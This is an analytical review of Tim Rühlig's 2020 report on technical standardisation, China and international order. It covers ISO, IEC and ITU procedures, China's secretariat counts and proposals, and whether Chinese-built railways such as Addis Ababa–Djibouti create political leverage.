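# Tim Rühlig's 2020 report on technical standardisation, China and international order

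## What the report is and how technical standards are made

*Technical standardisation, China and the future international order* is a 36-page study of how states are coming to compete over the specifications behind everyday products. Tim Rühlig, then a research fellow at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, wrote it for the Brussels office of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Green party. The foundation published it in March 2020. According to the launch invitation, the study examines how international technical standardisation is changing and becoming political, and how the European and Chinese systems differ. Rühlig's central claim is that China's state-directed approach could turn a field that companies had mostly run into one of competition between great powers. He sees the wider contest over high technology as another cause of this shift.

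Fägersten and Rühlig made an earlier version of the argument in *China's standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe* (2019). They traced China's influence to the reform of its domestic system, its work inside international organisations and its building projects abroad. The 2020 report discusses these in the same order and has a separate chapter on Europe's own system.

### The evidence

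Rühlig held 42 interviews in China and 65 outside it, mostly in Europe, and anonymised them all. The report also uses figures from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the German standards body DIN.

Interviews suit the subject because people who sit on committees know why a proposal failed or who briefed a delegation beforehand, and little of that is published. Anonymity probably made some of them franker, especially in China, but it also prevents readers from weighing a remark against the speaker's position. A European engineer whose employer competes with a Chinese firm, for example, may have firm views about Chinese motives without knowing what those motives are. The 107 interviews are also not a representative sample, so they can show that a practice exists and how insiders explain it, but not how common it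 is. The figures from ISO and IEC show who holds which post, but not what the holder does with it.

Rühlig also sat on the China Task Force of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organisations. There he could observe closely how European standards officials deal with China. He was also part of a system that the report urges Europe to preserve.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of safety or quality. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Rühlig's examples include USB, Wi-Fi and screws. A bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both makers follow the same diameter and thread, and a phone can join a hotel's wireless network because the phone and router encode signals in the same way. Fägersten and Rühlig also cite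 A4 paper, which fits printers all over the world.

Separate organisations cover general, electrotechnical and telecommunications standards, and Europe repeats the international division:

| Field | International | European |
|---|---|---|
| General | ISO | European Committee for Standardization (CEN) |
| Electrotechnical | IEC | European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) |
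| Telecommunications | International Telecommunication Union (ITU); 3GPP | European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) |

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. The ITU is a United Nations agency whose members are states. 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecommunications bodies, writes the main mobile network standards.

### From proposal to published standard

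Suppose German manufacturers want an international standard for a new kind of screw head. They would normally go through DIN, which can submit a proposal to the ISO technical committee for the field, where experts draft and negotiate standards. The *ISO/IEC Directives* set out the procedure from there (the current edition is ISO/IEC, 2026). Rossi (2026) gave 5 October 2026 as the date when one common rulebook would replace the two organisations' separate supplements. Rühlig wrote when an older edition was in force, but the main stages were the same.

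DIN's proposal must name a project leader and should, if possible, include a first draft. The committee's participating members, the national bodies that signed up to work on the subject, then have twelve weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. At least four of the approving members must also promise experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. A single country therefore cannot start a project that no other country wants to staff, unless the central management board grants an exception.

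A working group of experts then writes the text. National bodies appoint most of them, but under the ISO/IEC rules they act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. Once they agree on a working draft, it goes to the whole committee, usually for eight weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment and may go through several drafts before the chair decides there is consensus.

Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests are important and whether opposition is sustained. An objector has a right to a hearing and can appeal, but has no veto. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can be enough to move the draft forward.

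The draft then goes to the national bodies of all member countries for a twelve-week vote known as the enquiry. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second count includes countries that took no part in the drafting. If 24 participating members vote on the screw head, 17 for and 7 against, the draft passes the two-thirds test. But if another 16 countries vote and 4 of them object, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5%, and the draft fails. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

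A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the national bodies normally vote again, over six weeks and with the same thresholds, on a final text that they can only accept or reject.

One national body runs the committee's secretariat throughout. It draws up agendas, helps to set priorities and deadlines, compiles the comments and, with the chair, proposes what to do next. ISO/IEC require it to act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside its national position, but it still has some discretion, for instance over how soon a draft is discussed or whether it needs another round. Fägersten and Rühlig treat the distribution of secretariats as the most important measure of influence in ISO and IEC, because committees develop the standards. It is a reasonable measure of the opportunity to influence standards,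 but a secretariat cannot get a text approved if the members vote it down. If two participating members reject its plan to revise a draft or send it to the enquiry, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting.

### Why a voluntary standard binds

Firms follow technical standards mostly because of market pressure. Nobody has to make screws with the common thread, but a firm that uses its own will find few buyers with matching nuts. Large customers also write standards into their contracts, so suppliers have to comply to get the order.

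Legislators add to the pressure to follow standards when they require a machine to be safe but leave the details to a standard. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a European standard that the Commission has listed for this purpose, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The manufacturer can prove safety another way, but this usually takes more time and money.

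Trade law extends the effect across borders. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that regulates a product must use the relevant international standard as a basis for its rules, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, for instance because of climate, geography or a basic technological problem. A regulation that follows the international standard and serves a listed goal such as health, safety or national security is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other governments can try to rebut that presumption. If a government departs from the standard and its regulation may significantly affect trade, it must notify other countries and take their comments. The people who shape an international standard therefore influence where regulators start, even in countries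 that sent no expert to the committee.

A dispute over tinned fish showed the limits of this obligation. A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*. This excluded a Peruvian fish that an international food standard allowed sellers to market as a kind of sardine. According to the summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the trade organisation's Appellate Body put the burden of proof on Peru, the complaining country, which had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate for Europe's aims. Peru did so. The judges also held that a standard can count under the agreement even if the body behind it did not adopt it by consensus.

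Enforcement has since weakened. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, three months before Rühlig's report came out, because the United States would not agree to new appointments. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reported that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request to fill the vacancies for the 98th time. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, so the ruling is not binding unless the parties have agreed on another route. The rules still guide regulators who want to avoid a dispute, but they offer less protection against a large economy that is willing to enter one.

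### Patents inside standards

Some standards describe technology that a company owns. A standard-essential patent covers an invention that everyone must use to follow the standard. Its owner can expect a fee from every firm that makes compliant products, including direct competitors. Without some restraint, the owner could wait until an industry had built its factories around the standard and then charge whatever it wanted.

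ISO and IEC address patents before they publish a standard. Participants must disclose any relevant patents they know of. The proposer then asks each owner to state that it is willing to negotiate licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner does not provide this statement, the committee may not include the invention without permission from the organisation's governing board. The rule commits the owner to fair terms but does not define a fair fee, which the parties negotiate outside ISO and IEC. If licences on such terms later prove unavailable, the standard goes back to the committee.

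Rühlig uses Nokia to show how much money can be involved. The Finnish company earned 1.65 billion euros from patent licences in 2017, or 7% of its revenue. But Nokia is near the top of the range, because it had sold its handset business and kept decades of inventions in mobile telephony, where standards contain far more patents than those for screws or paper. Most manufacturers pay such fees rather than collect them. They benefit from committee work mainly by learning early what a standard will require and steering it towards designs they already make.

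### The European and American systems

Europe has one recognised organisation for each field, and its standards take precedence over national ones. When CEN adopts a standard, its national members must withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, so a manufacturer faces one specification across the single market. In the American system, many private bodies compete to write standards, sometimes for the same product, and buyers decide which standard prevails. The American National Standards Institute accredits such bodies and represents the country in ISO, but does not write standards itself.

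Companies supply most of the experts who write standards on both sides of the Atlantic. Rühlig contrasts this with China, where the state issues many standards itself. But "private self-regulation" is too simple a label for Europe, because the Commission asks the European organisations for standards to support its laws. Rühlig's own chapter on the European system has "public private partnership" in its title. The difference from China is one of degree, and lies in who decides what a standard contains.

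Europe has also tied its system to the international one through treaty-like agreements between the organisations. The Vienna Agreement links CEN to ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC to IEC. Under both, the partners divide up projects and can vote on the same text in parallel, so that one round of drafting produces both a European and an international standard. Rühlig reports that 72% of CENELEC's standards are identical to IEC's, and 33% of CEN's to ISO's. Electrical goods cross borders in great numbers, which may explain part of the gap. The percentages do not show how many of the identical texts are international standards that Europe adopted and how many are European drafts that the rest of the world accepted. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung described it as common practice for EU member states to promote their own standards through ISO and IEC.

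The number of secretariats gives a better idea of Europe's position. By Rühlig's figures, European bodies hold about three and a half times as many as the United States in ISO (369 to 104) and more than four times as many in IEC (111 to 26). The European totals combine posts held by many countries, which do not always want the same thing, while a single member holds all the American posts. The figures also cover only ISO and IEC, the organisations around which Europe has built its system. Much American work takes place elsewhere. Wi-Fi, for example, uses standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association based in the United States, and the American totals do not include the committees that write them.

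## How the Chinese state steers standards at home and in ISO, IEC and ITU

Chinese companies do much of the drafting of China's standards, as companies in Europe and the United States do for theirs, but the Chinese state has more influence over what they draft. Between 2014 and 2018 China reformed a system in which state institutions had negotiated standards among themselves. The revised Standardisation Law, in force since 2018, recognises five types of standard.

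The Dutch research institute Clingendael describes how national, sector and local standards work under the new law. The strategy that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in October 2021 is a good guide to association and enterprise standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, offers an English version, *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021).

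| Type | Who issues it | How the state steers it |
|---|---|---|
| National | SAC | SAC approves projects; only national standards can be mandatory |
| Sector | Ministries | Drafting committees report to the ministry for their industry |
| Local | Provincial and other local authorities | Local governments choose the subjects |
| Association | Industry associations | Quality plans, pilot schemes and the prospect of adoption as a government standard |
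| Enterprise | Single companies | Companies declare their own standards and officials check compliance |

By Rühlig's figures, China had 36,877 national, 62,262 sector and 9,790 association standards in September 2019. Association standards made up 9% of these. Their share was low partly because ministries had been issuing standards for decades, while the revised law was less than two years old.

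Officials rarely settle the technical content of standards. Rühlig found that ministries lack the expertise and leave most of this work to industry. Clingendael similarly reports that public and private experts sit together on the drafting committees, institutes attached to ministries develop some standards, and the state keeps formal leadership. Rühlig uses "state-directed" to mean that officials decide which fields matter and which projects go ahead, while engineers debate details such as test methods and tolerances.

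Most Chinese standards are legally voluntary, but Rühlig reports that firms often treat them as mandatory. One likely reason is that officials can consider compliance with voluntary standards in decisions that firms cannot avoid, so a firm that ignores a standard may lose a tender even if it breaks no law. In the Outline, the State Council calls for regulations to cite standards and for standards to be used in public procurement, certification and market access. It also wants the social credit system, a set of government records on whether firms follow the rules, to cover compliance with standards.

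Rühlig (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, surveyed and interviewed members of the European Chamber of Commerce in China about Chinese standard setting. A significant share of European firms already took part, but members also described informal limits on their voting rights, high fees and exclusion from information exchange. Good government contacts helped. Information technology was among the sectors with the most opportunities and also among those with barriers, so access probably depends on the committee. The Chamber lobbies for wider access, and its members had a reason to stress the obstacles.

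### China Standards 2035 and the 2021 Outline

SAC launched China Standards 2035 in 2018 as a research project on how to reform the standardisation system further. Clingendael treats it as one of a series of industrial strategies, following Made in China 2025, and links it to plans to shape global standards for 5G and AI. In 2020 Rühlig, unusually, interpreted it as a market-leaning reform that SAC supported and ministries and provinces opposed. The ministries had an obvious motive, because they would lose a way of directing their industries if they stopped issuing sector standards. But if reformers were more willing than their opponents to talk to a European researcher, his interviews would make the project look more liberal than it was.

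The Outline, published 19 months after Rühlig's report, allows a partial check of his account. In it, the State Council continued the move towards the market. It wanted government and the market to have equal weight in supplying standards by 2025, with the market supplying a much larger share than before. It also promised to develop association standards "vigorously" and to let foreign-invested companies take part in standardisation according to law.

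Rühlig pointed out in December 2021 that two ideas from the research project were missing: streamlining the domestic system and creating a Chinese-dominated international standards organisation, the "BRI Regional Standards Forum". Sector and local standards remained, although the State Council wanted better coordination and an end to their use for local protectionism. This is consistent with the resistance Rühlig had described, but the omissions don't establish who objected. He also cautioned that officials might still be considering both ideas.

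The Outline affirms the Communist Party's overall leadership over standardisation and directs provinces to include the subject when they evaluate political performance. Local officials therefore have a career incentive to produce standards, even though the central authorities want fewer and better ones. Rühlig concluded in 2021 that the system had moved from "state-controlled" to "state-centric" and would stay that way for the foreseeable future.

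In the Outline, the State Council set a target of converting more than 85% of international standards into domestic ones. Teleanu (2021), in *The geopolitics of digital standards*, describes this as aligning 85% of domestic standards with international ones, which is a different ratio. China could adopt nearly every international standard and still have tens of thousands of its own with no foreign counterpart. Teleanu also cites an estimate that only about a third of SAC's national standards follow international ones fully or in part.

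### How the system works abroad

SAC represents China in ISO and IEC, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology represents it in ITU. A Chinese company that wants a new ISO project therefore goes through a state agency, whereas a German company goes through DIN, a private association. Around 870 Chinese committees mirror ISO and IEC committees and subcommittees. They read the international drafts, collect comments from domestic experts and decide how China will vote.

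Europeans and Americans also have mirror committees, but Rühlig argues that the Chinese state can bring ministries, research institutes and companies behind one position before the delegates travel. It also supports national champions, large firms that can afford to send engineers to the same committees year after year. Early commercialisation helps these firms because delegates whose company has already sold a technology widely in China can point to a working product, while a rival may have only a design.

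Teleanu cites reports that central and regional governments also pay companies up to one million yuan (about $155,000) a year for leading the development of standards in major organisations. Some schemes reportedly reward a proposal whether or not a committee adopts it.

Much of this is ordinary practice. Rühlig wrote in 2021 that China's strategies did not differ radically from those of Western states, and that the difference lay in the authorities' systematic support. The evidence on voting is less clear. Teleanu notes that EU countries often act as a bloc, and that Americans once complained about it. Clingendael reports the opposite, that European countries often split while China persuades others to vote with it. Both accounts draw on what practitioners say, which is weaker evidence than vote records would be, and none of Teleanu's 27 interviewees was a Chinese participant.

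### Counting secretariats

Rühlig measured China's rise in ISO mainly by the posts it held. Between 2011 and 2018, China's share of committee secretariats grew from 5% to 8.21%, and its share of working group secretariats from 2% to 6.58%. The increase in working groups may matter more, because they write the first drafts. At the end of 2012, ISO counted only 75 working groups with a Chinese convenor, compared with 534 with an American one.

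By December 2019 China held 63 secretariats in ISO and 10 in IEC. The table shows how many ISO posts three countries held in 2012 (ISO's own count), 2019 (Rühlig's), 2021 (Teleanu's) and 2025 (Clingendael's).

| Country | December 2012 | December 2019 | November 2021 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 51 | 63 | 68 | 90 |
| Germany | 131 | 132 | 132 | 134 |
| United States | 119 | 104 | 98 | 92 |

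By these numbers, China gained 27 secretariats after Rühlig's count, Germany gained 2 and the United States lost 12. Clingendael's text ranks China second in the world, but its table shows the United States with two more posts than China.

The 2019 and 2025 counts appear to cover the same kinds of committee. Clingendael labels its column "TC", for technical committee, but lists China as taking part in 778. ISO (2024) reported 268 technical committees for 2023, plus 498 subcommittees, so the column must include both. Rühlig's figures must also include both, because he counts 369 European secretariats, while ISO (2019) listed 248 technical committees, plus 501 subcommittees.

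China's starting figure is less certain. Teleanu's series gives it 79 ISO secretariats in 2019, 66 in 2020 and 68 in 2021, but a loss of 13 posts in one year seems unlikely. An official Chinese report cited in SESEC's *China in International Standardization* gave a 2019 total of 88 for ISO and IEC together, compared with 73 in Rühlig's count. Teleanu's 79 plus the 10 in IEC makes 89, close to the official 88. Both higher figures may come from a broader way of counting, perhaps one that included secretariats shared between two countries. If 79 is the right starting point, China gained only 11 ISO secretariats by 2025.

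China's growth is safer to measure from November 2021, because Teleanu's count for that month lists three shared secretariats separately. China held 68 secretariats then, or 71 with those three, and 90 a little over three years later. The growth that Rühlig described therefore continued, though its exact size since 2019 is in doubt. ISO must have had at least 778 committees and subcommittees in 2025, so China ran at most 11.6% of them, compared with 8.4% on Rühlig's 2019 count.

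State direction cannot fully explain such a rise in secretariats. Japan's total grew from 35 in 2000 to 81 in 2021, and South Korea's from none to 20. As industries grow, they have more engineers to send to standards committees and benefit more from sending them.

Teleanu identified 100 ISO committees and subcommittees that deal with digital technology. China took part in all of them but ran only 7, while the United States ran 24 and Germany 16. China held about 9% of all secretariats at the time, so it was slightly weaker in the fields that worry foreign governments most. Its share of finished standards was even smaller. The European Chamber estimated that China was responsible for just 1.8% of international technical standards, Reuters reported in 2021.

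### Proposals and standards that China "led"

It is easier for China to submit more proposals than to win more posts. China proposed 238 new standards in ISO and IEC in 2019, according to SAC figures that Teleanu cites. It proposed 318 in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from China's market regulator reported in 吴 (2026), *今年前9月中国牵头制定国际标准220项*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 424, which is 78% more than in 2019 and equals growth of roughly 9% a year. Clingendael states that China has raised its proposals by 20% every year since 2020, which would imply more than 800 in 2026.

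Submitting more proposals does not bring China proportionally more influence. Practitioners told Clingendael that the volume can slow committees down and that quality does not always keep up. Some of Teleanu's interviewees thought the quality had improved and that it was unfair to call most Chinese proposals trivial. Even a weak proposal can influence a committee's work by taking up its time, but that does little to sell products.

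The regulator also announced that China had led the development of 220 ISO and IEC standards from January to September 2026, bringing its total to 2,368. In November it said China had led 78 standards on artificial intelligence, a subject that Rühlig's 2020 report does not discuss. Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 on common matters such as data governance and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities. The regulator gave no period for the 78, so they may not all be part of the 220. Neither announcement defines "led", but the figures probably count projects that China proposed or that had a Chinese project leader. Such a role lets China shape the initial text but not decide the final version, and it does not require a secretariat. In November 2021 China held no secretariats in the joint ISO and IEC committee on information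 technology, whose field includes AI.

### The ITU

Rühlig says little about ITU in his 2020 report except that a Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, was its secretary-general. Zhao held the post from 2015 to 2022, after eight years as head of ITU's standards bureau and eight as deputy secretary-general. The omission matters because ITU does not fit Rühlig's broader account, in which China is politicising a private field. ITU was an organisation of states long before China had much influence there, although companies can also join and do much of the technical work. In October 2021, the United States had 118 member organisations of all kinds in ITU, compared with China's 86.

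Leadership posts have changed hands much faster in ITU's standards arm than in ISO. Teleanu compared two of the multi-year study periods in which ITU organises its work. Between 2001–2004 and 2021, the number of chair and vice-chair posts held by American organisations fell from 22 to 5, while the number held by Chinese organisations rose from 1 to 25. Over the same period, the number of rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions, fell from 60 to 16 for American organisations and rose from 3 to 89 for Chinese ones. Western companies had reportedly reduced their participation, which left room for others.

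Chinese organisations also submit the most documents. In 2019 Chinese companies sent ITU 830 technical specifications for wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined, according to Clingendael. But ITU decides largely by consensus, so determined opponents can block a proposal no matter how many documents its supporters submit.

New IP is the best-known example. In September 2019 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three national champions (Huawei and two state-owned telecoms operators) jointly asked ITU to consider designing a new set of internet protocols. Critics objected that the plan would duplicate work elsewhere, could make surveillance easier and belonged in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers develop internet standards. Related questions went to two ITU study groups, which could not agree to take them up.

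A proposal on facial recognition also failed. China Telecom submitted it in 2019 as a set of requirements for video surveillance systems that would compare images against a searchable database of facial features. The uses ranged from police searching for suspects to shops identifying customers. Critics, many of them European, argued that software that detects age or skin colour could enable discrimination, and that legislators should first decide when anyone may use it. In June 2020 ITU moved the draft to a stricter approval procedure, and in April 2021 the working party dropped it.

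That defeat was an exception. Teleanu found that ITU's agenda for the study period that began in 2017 included 33 projects on surveillance, all led by editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 ITU had approved 15 and dropped 2, and the other 16 were still under study. One approved text, from 2019, describes how users could search large amounts of video for a person by face, body features or clothing colour.

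## How the report says standards become political leverage

China's gains in ISO, IEC and ITU matter politically only if influence over standards gives one state power over another. In the 2020 report, Rühlig distinguishes three views of standards, which can all be true of the same standard. In the purely technical view, a standard records a good engineering solution, so it hardly matters who proposed it. Others see standards as corporate power, because the firm whose design wins can collect patent fees while its rivals pay to redesign their products. People who see standards as state power add that a government can use the resulting dependence for its own purposes.

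Rühlig takes the idea of an "order" from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who study how fairly stable rules and practices define appropriate behaviour. The order in standard-setting includes voting thresholds, committee posts and habits, such as the expectation that engineers will argue from test results rather than a ministry's instructions. It could therefore change without anyone rewriting the rules if enough delegates stopped trusting the others to judge proposals on technical merit.

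### From a railway loan to political pressure

Rühlig's main example of state power is a railway. Railway standards are still largely national or regional, so a line that follows one country's specifications may not suit another country's trains or signals. If a country borrows from China to build such a line, the argument runs in five steps:

| Step | Basis in Rühlig's account |
|---|---|
| China offers a loan and construction as one package | Documented practice |
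| The builders design the line to Chinese standards | Documented for some projects |
| Only suppliers who use those standards can repair or extend it | Inferred from the engineering |
| The borrower depends on Chinese firms for critical infrastructure | Inferred |
| China obtains political concessions | A possibility, with no actual case |

The third step depends on which parts of the line are unique to China. The last step, which turns a commercial problem into a political one, has the least support.

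Rühlig's *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards* (2021) described a less visible form of pressure. China might never have to ask for anything, because the borrower, fearing for the railway, would hesitate to confront it over an important issue. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a government that keeps quiet may be worried about its railway, its debts or its exports, or may agree with China. A fair test would compare countries whose Chinese loans came with Chinese standards to those whose loans did not, but Rühlig does not attempt one.

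### What the standards agreements are worth

China also promotes its standards through agreements with other governments. Its main economic planning agency issued an action plan in 2015 for harmonising standards along the Belt and Road, and another at the end of 2017 with targets for 2020. China began translating its standards into foreign languages as well. Rühlig counted 85 agreements with 49 countries and regions, which had risen to 90 agreements with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. He reported that Turkmenistan had adopted 83 Chinese standards.

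The Turkmenistan case is better evidence than the number of agreements, because adopting a standard can change what suppliers have to build, while an agreement may only promise cooperation. Some of Rühlig's interviewees called the agreements empty, and in 2021 he wrote that Chinese experts considered most of them "paper tigers". In a 2023 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise also describe them as largely ceremonial.

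Rühlig also found Chinese exporters who preferred international standards. A company that sells to fifty countries saves money by making one version of its product, so it has little reason to help a ministry spread national standards.

In 2025 Clingendael still used the September 2019 total but drew a different conclusion. China signs these deals country by country and sector by sector, and Clingendael took this as a sign that China was not trying to replace ISO and IEC. In its view, partners that adopt Chinese standards would become more likely to vote for them in those organisations. Rühlig had stressed instead that infrastructure projects let China spread its standards without going through those organisations.

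ISO's voting rules allow what Clingendael describes, but a bloc can use them more easily to stop drafts than to pass them. A large group of partners could defeat a text at the enquiry stage without having helped draft it. Passing a Chinese draft depends mainly on the committee's participating members, and many developing countries lack the experts to join them. Clingendael cites no voting records showing that partners vote with China. If the agreements are as empty as Rühlig's interviewees said, they probably win China few votes and create little dependence.

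In 2021, Rühlig left open whether the proposed BRI Standards Forum would become a rival to ISO and IEC or a place where partners agreed on positions before ISO and IEC meetings. Fuchs, in *Cooperation and contestation*, quotes a European standards official who believed China wanted such a forum, "but we don't see that happening yet". The forum's absence from the 2021 Outline also fits Clingendael's interpretation better than the fear of a rival organisation.

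### The Addis Ababa–Djibouti railway

In 2021 Rühlig named four railways where lock-in was a concern: Jakarta–Bandung, Abuja–Kaduna, China–Laos and Ethiopia–Djibouti. The Ethiopian line is a good test of his argument because the development-finance researcher Yunnan Chen did interviews there in 2018 and 2019 and compared it with a neighbouring line that a Turkish firm built.

The loan did come as part of a package. Chen's *Addis–Djibouti Railway* (2021) reports that Ethiopia first discussed restoring an old French-built line with European lenders, but could not secure a French loan. In 2013 the Export–Import Bank of China agreed to lend it $2.5 billion, 70% of the construction costs on the Ethiopian side. In return, Ethiopia had to use Chinese contractors and railway technology. Chen's policy brief for SAIS-CARI (2021), a Johns Hopkins University research programme, reports that Ethiopia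 also had to let a Chinese firm supervise the work on its behalf instead of Sweroad, the firm it preferred.

The builders of the Addis Ababa-Djibouti railway used Chinese design standards and a Chinese signalling system. But the track gauge and voltage follow international standards, according to Global Infrastructure Hub's *Addis Ababa-Djibouti Railway*. Rühlig lists gauge and voltage among the features that can tie a railway to one supplier. Any lock-in here must therefore come mainly from the signalling and the trains.

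The Turkish firm Yapı Merkezi built a branch from Awash, on the Chinese line, to Weldiya in the north. It used European signalling but had to adapt features such as tunnels and curves to Chinese standards and the larger Chinese locomotives. To run trains across both lines, the Ethiopian railway corporation needs extra equipment on the tracks and in the locomotives, and staff who can work with both systems. This is a serious expense for a company short of cash, but it does not rule out other suppliers. Rühlig's 2021 statement that the countries concerned must rely "exclusively" on Chinese suppliers to extend their networks is therefore too strong for Ethiopia.

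Dependence on Chinese firms has lasted longer on the main line. The South China Morning Post reported that two Chinese contractors ran it for six years before handing it to the railway's own company. Xinhua Silk Road's *Chinese, Ethiopian companies sign deal for sustainable Ethiopia-Djibouti Railway operation* (2025) reports that this company has since signed a five-year technical consultancy agreement with one of the builders, starting in January 2026. The agreement may reflect lock-in, or just the usual advantage of having a builder help maintain what it built.

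The railway serves a vital route, since more than 90% of Ethiopia's foreign trade goes through the port of Djibouti. But the railway had not become indispensable by the time of Chen's research. Few exporters used it, about 95% of its cargo in early 2019 was imports, and power failures and unrest interrupted the service.

Chen documents concessions by China but reports no political concession by Ethiopia. When Ethiopia ran short of foreign currency in 2018, it postponed its railway payments to China for a year while continuing to pay its private European lenders. China then agreed to extend the repayment period from 10 to 30 years, although Chen's *Financing Ethiopia's Railways with China and Turkey* gives the new period as 20 years. The Chinese state insurer of the loan suffered substantial losses, and the contractors kept working even though Ethiopia owed them money.

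Ethiopia had less power over the contractors. Its railway agencies once had to ask the Chinese embassy's commercial office to press the contractors to pay for equipment. In *Laying the Tracks*, Chen (2021) compares this with the Turkish project and concludes that the political relationship with China made finance easier to get, while the commercial relationship in the Turkish project gave Ethiopia more say over the builder.

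China's clearest source of pressure was also financial. The Export–Import Bank stopped funding the planned line from Weldiya to Mekele because the Addis Ababa–Djibouti railway had performed badly. It could have done the same if both railways had used European standards throughout. The Ethiopian case therefore supports the early steps of Rühlig's argument, weakens the claim about suppliers and provides no evidence that standards gave China political leverage.

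### China as a model for other states

Rühlig's other main claim, which does not depend on lock-in, is that other states may copy China's state-directed approach if it appears to work, and that governments may start making decisions that companies and engineers make now. In 2021 he added that the more participants see standards as political, the less they will choose solutions on technical grounds. He insists that the United States contributes to this politicisation at least as much as China does.

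American policy gives some support to that point. In *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), the Washington think tank ITIF criticised US national security officials for treating a rise in Chinese submissions as a rise in Chinese influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought that disrupting the system, for instance by withdrawing public funding or banning Chinese participants, was riskier for Washington than letting standards organisations continue their work.

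In *The tech standards that shape the future* (2024), the European Council on Foreign Relations observed that Western states had moved towards more government intervention in standards. This is close to the outcome Rühlig feared, but Western governments were responding to China as a rival rather than adopting it as a model.

Developing countries have a different reason to prefer a larger role for states. In their 2021 LeidenAsiaCentre report, *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies*, Voo and Creemers point out that industry-led standards organisations are open to everyone in name, "but so is the Ritz". A government with few technical experts may feel better represented in ITU, where member states vote. But supporting ITU is much easier than copying China's domestic system, which relies on many officials, state research institutes and large companies.

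Rühlig and ten Brink (2021), in *The Externalization of China's Technical Standardization Approach*, also qualify the idea that China is bringing politics into a neutral field. They argue that the most technologically advanced countries have always shaped international standard-setting by exporting their domestic systems. Industry-led standardisation was therefore partly a Western export, and China is likewise exporting a system that gives the state more control.

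### What the critics' evidence covers

Voo and Creemers describe the risks of Chinese influence as "more asserted than they are demonstrated". They consider it unlikely that China will gain decisive influence in any major standards organisation in the foreseeable future, because these organisations seek consensus and engineers from competing firms check each other's proposals. Licensing rules offer further protection. A 5G phone contains Huawei inventions but works on networks without Huawei equipment. If China banned exports of the technology, other governments could order compulsory licences for the patents.

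Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for signs of manipulation in 15 submissions from American private-sector organisations to a US government inquiry. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed without giving an example. Some may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation from China or an excessive response from Washington. Press reports described two telecommunications meetings at which Chinese participants had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise tentatively concluded that such attempts were rare and mostly unsuccessful. ECFR similarly judged that China had largely played by the rules, and that politically motivated standards rarely spread unless they offer users a technical or economic advantage.

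This evidence weakens the fear that China is taking over the committees, but it is less relevant to lock-in. A manufacturer can ignore a bad ISO standard, but a government that needs a loan cannot easily refuse the standards that come with it, which need no approval from an international committee. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of lock-in apart from a handful of railways. They were also unsure how central standards were to the problem, and the Ethiopian case supports that doubt.

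Voo and Creemers take a broader form of dependence more seriously. A country that buys a Chinese telecommunications network is likely to buy compatible equipment from the same company later. This can happen even if the network follows international standards. They also note that China's own mobile and wireless standards had failed to spread abroad, and that China did not yet have enough market power to turn domestic standards into global ones.

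### A fuller account of power in 2021

Fägersten and Rühlig's earlier brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs classified China's power in technical standardisation by its sources. In 2021 Rühlig classified that power by its effects, which he called economic, legal, political and discursive.

Companies whose technology becomes part of a standard can earn patent income and spend less on redesigning their products. By Rühlig's figures, Chinese companies held about a third of the patents declared essential to 5G, compared with about 7% for 4G. This is a large increase in activity, but treating it as a measure of power would overstate what is known, because patents differ in importance and many licence fees are confidential.

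International standards have legal power because trade rules favour them. Rühlig goes too far when he writes that failing to comply with the 5G-related standards would violate those rules, since they apply to governments' regulations and allow exceptions. Sheehan and Feldgoise identify a more specific danger, that China could get a domestic standard adopted at ITU, where they consider the safeguards weak, and then require foreign companies to follow it in China as an "international" standard.

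Rühlig includes lock-in and possible effects on security in the political power that standards can confer. Some experts warn that a technology's developer knows its weaknesses best, while others answer that standardisation exposes the design to engineers from rival countries. Rühlig leaves this dispute open.

Rühlig defines discursive power as the ability to influence what people regard as normal technology. His example is the choice of Wi-Fi over WAPI, a Chinese alternative that promised better performance but worse privacy. However, international bodies rejected WAPI mostly over procedural issues, so the case shows that a standard can favour privacy even when privacy was not the deciding reason for choosing it.

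Up to 70% of new Chinese standards came from international standards in the late 1990s, compared with 54% in 2005 and no more than 21% in 2017. Rühlig inferred that China had become less willing to use international standards at home, and took this as a sign that it joins international organisations mainly to gain power. But a country that develops more technology will probably write more standards of its own, and its companies have commercial reasons to promote them abroad.

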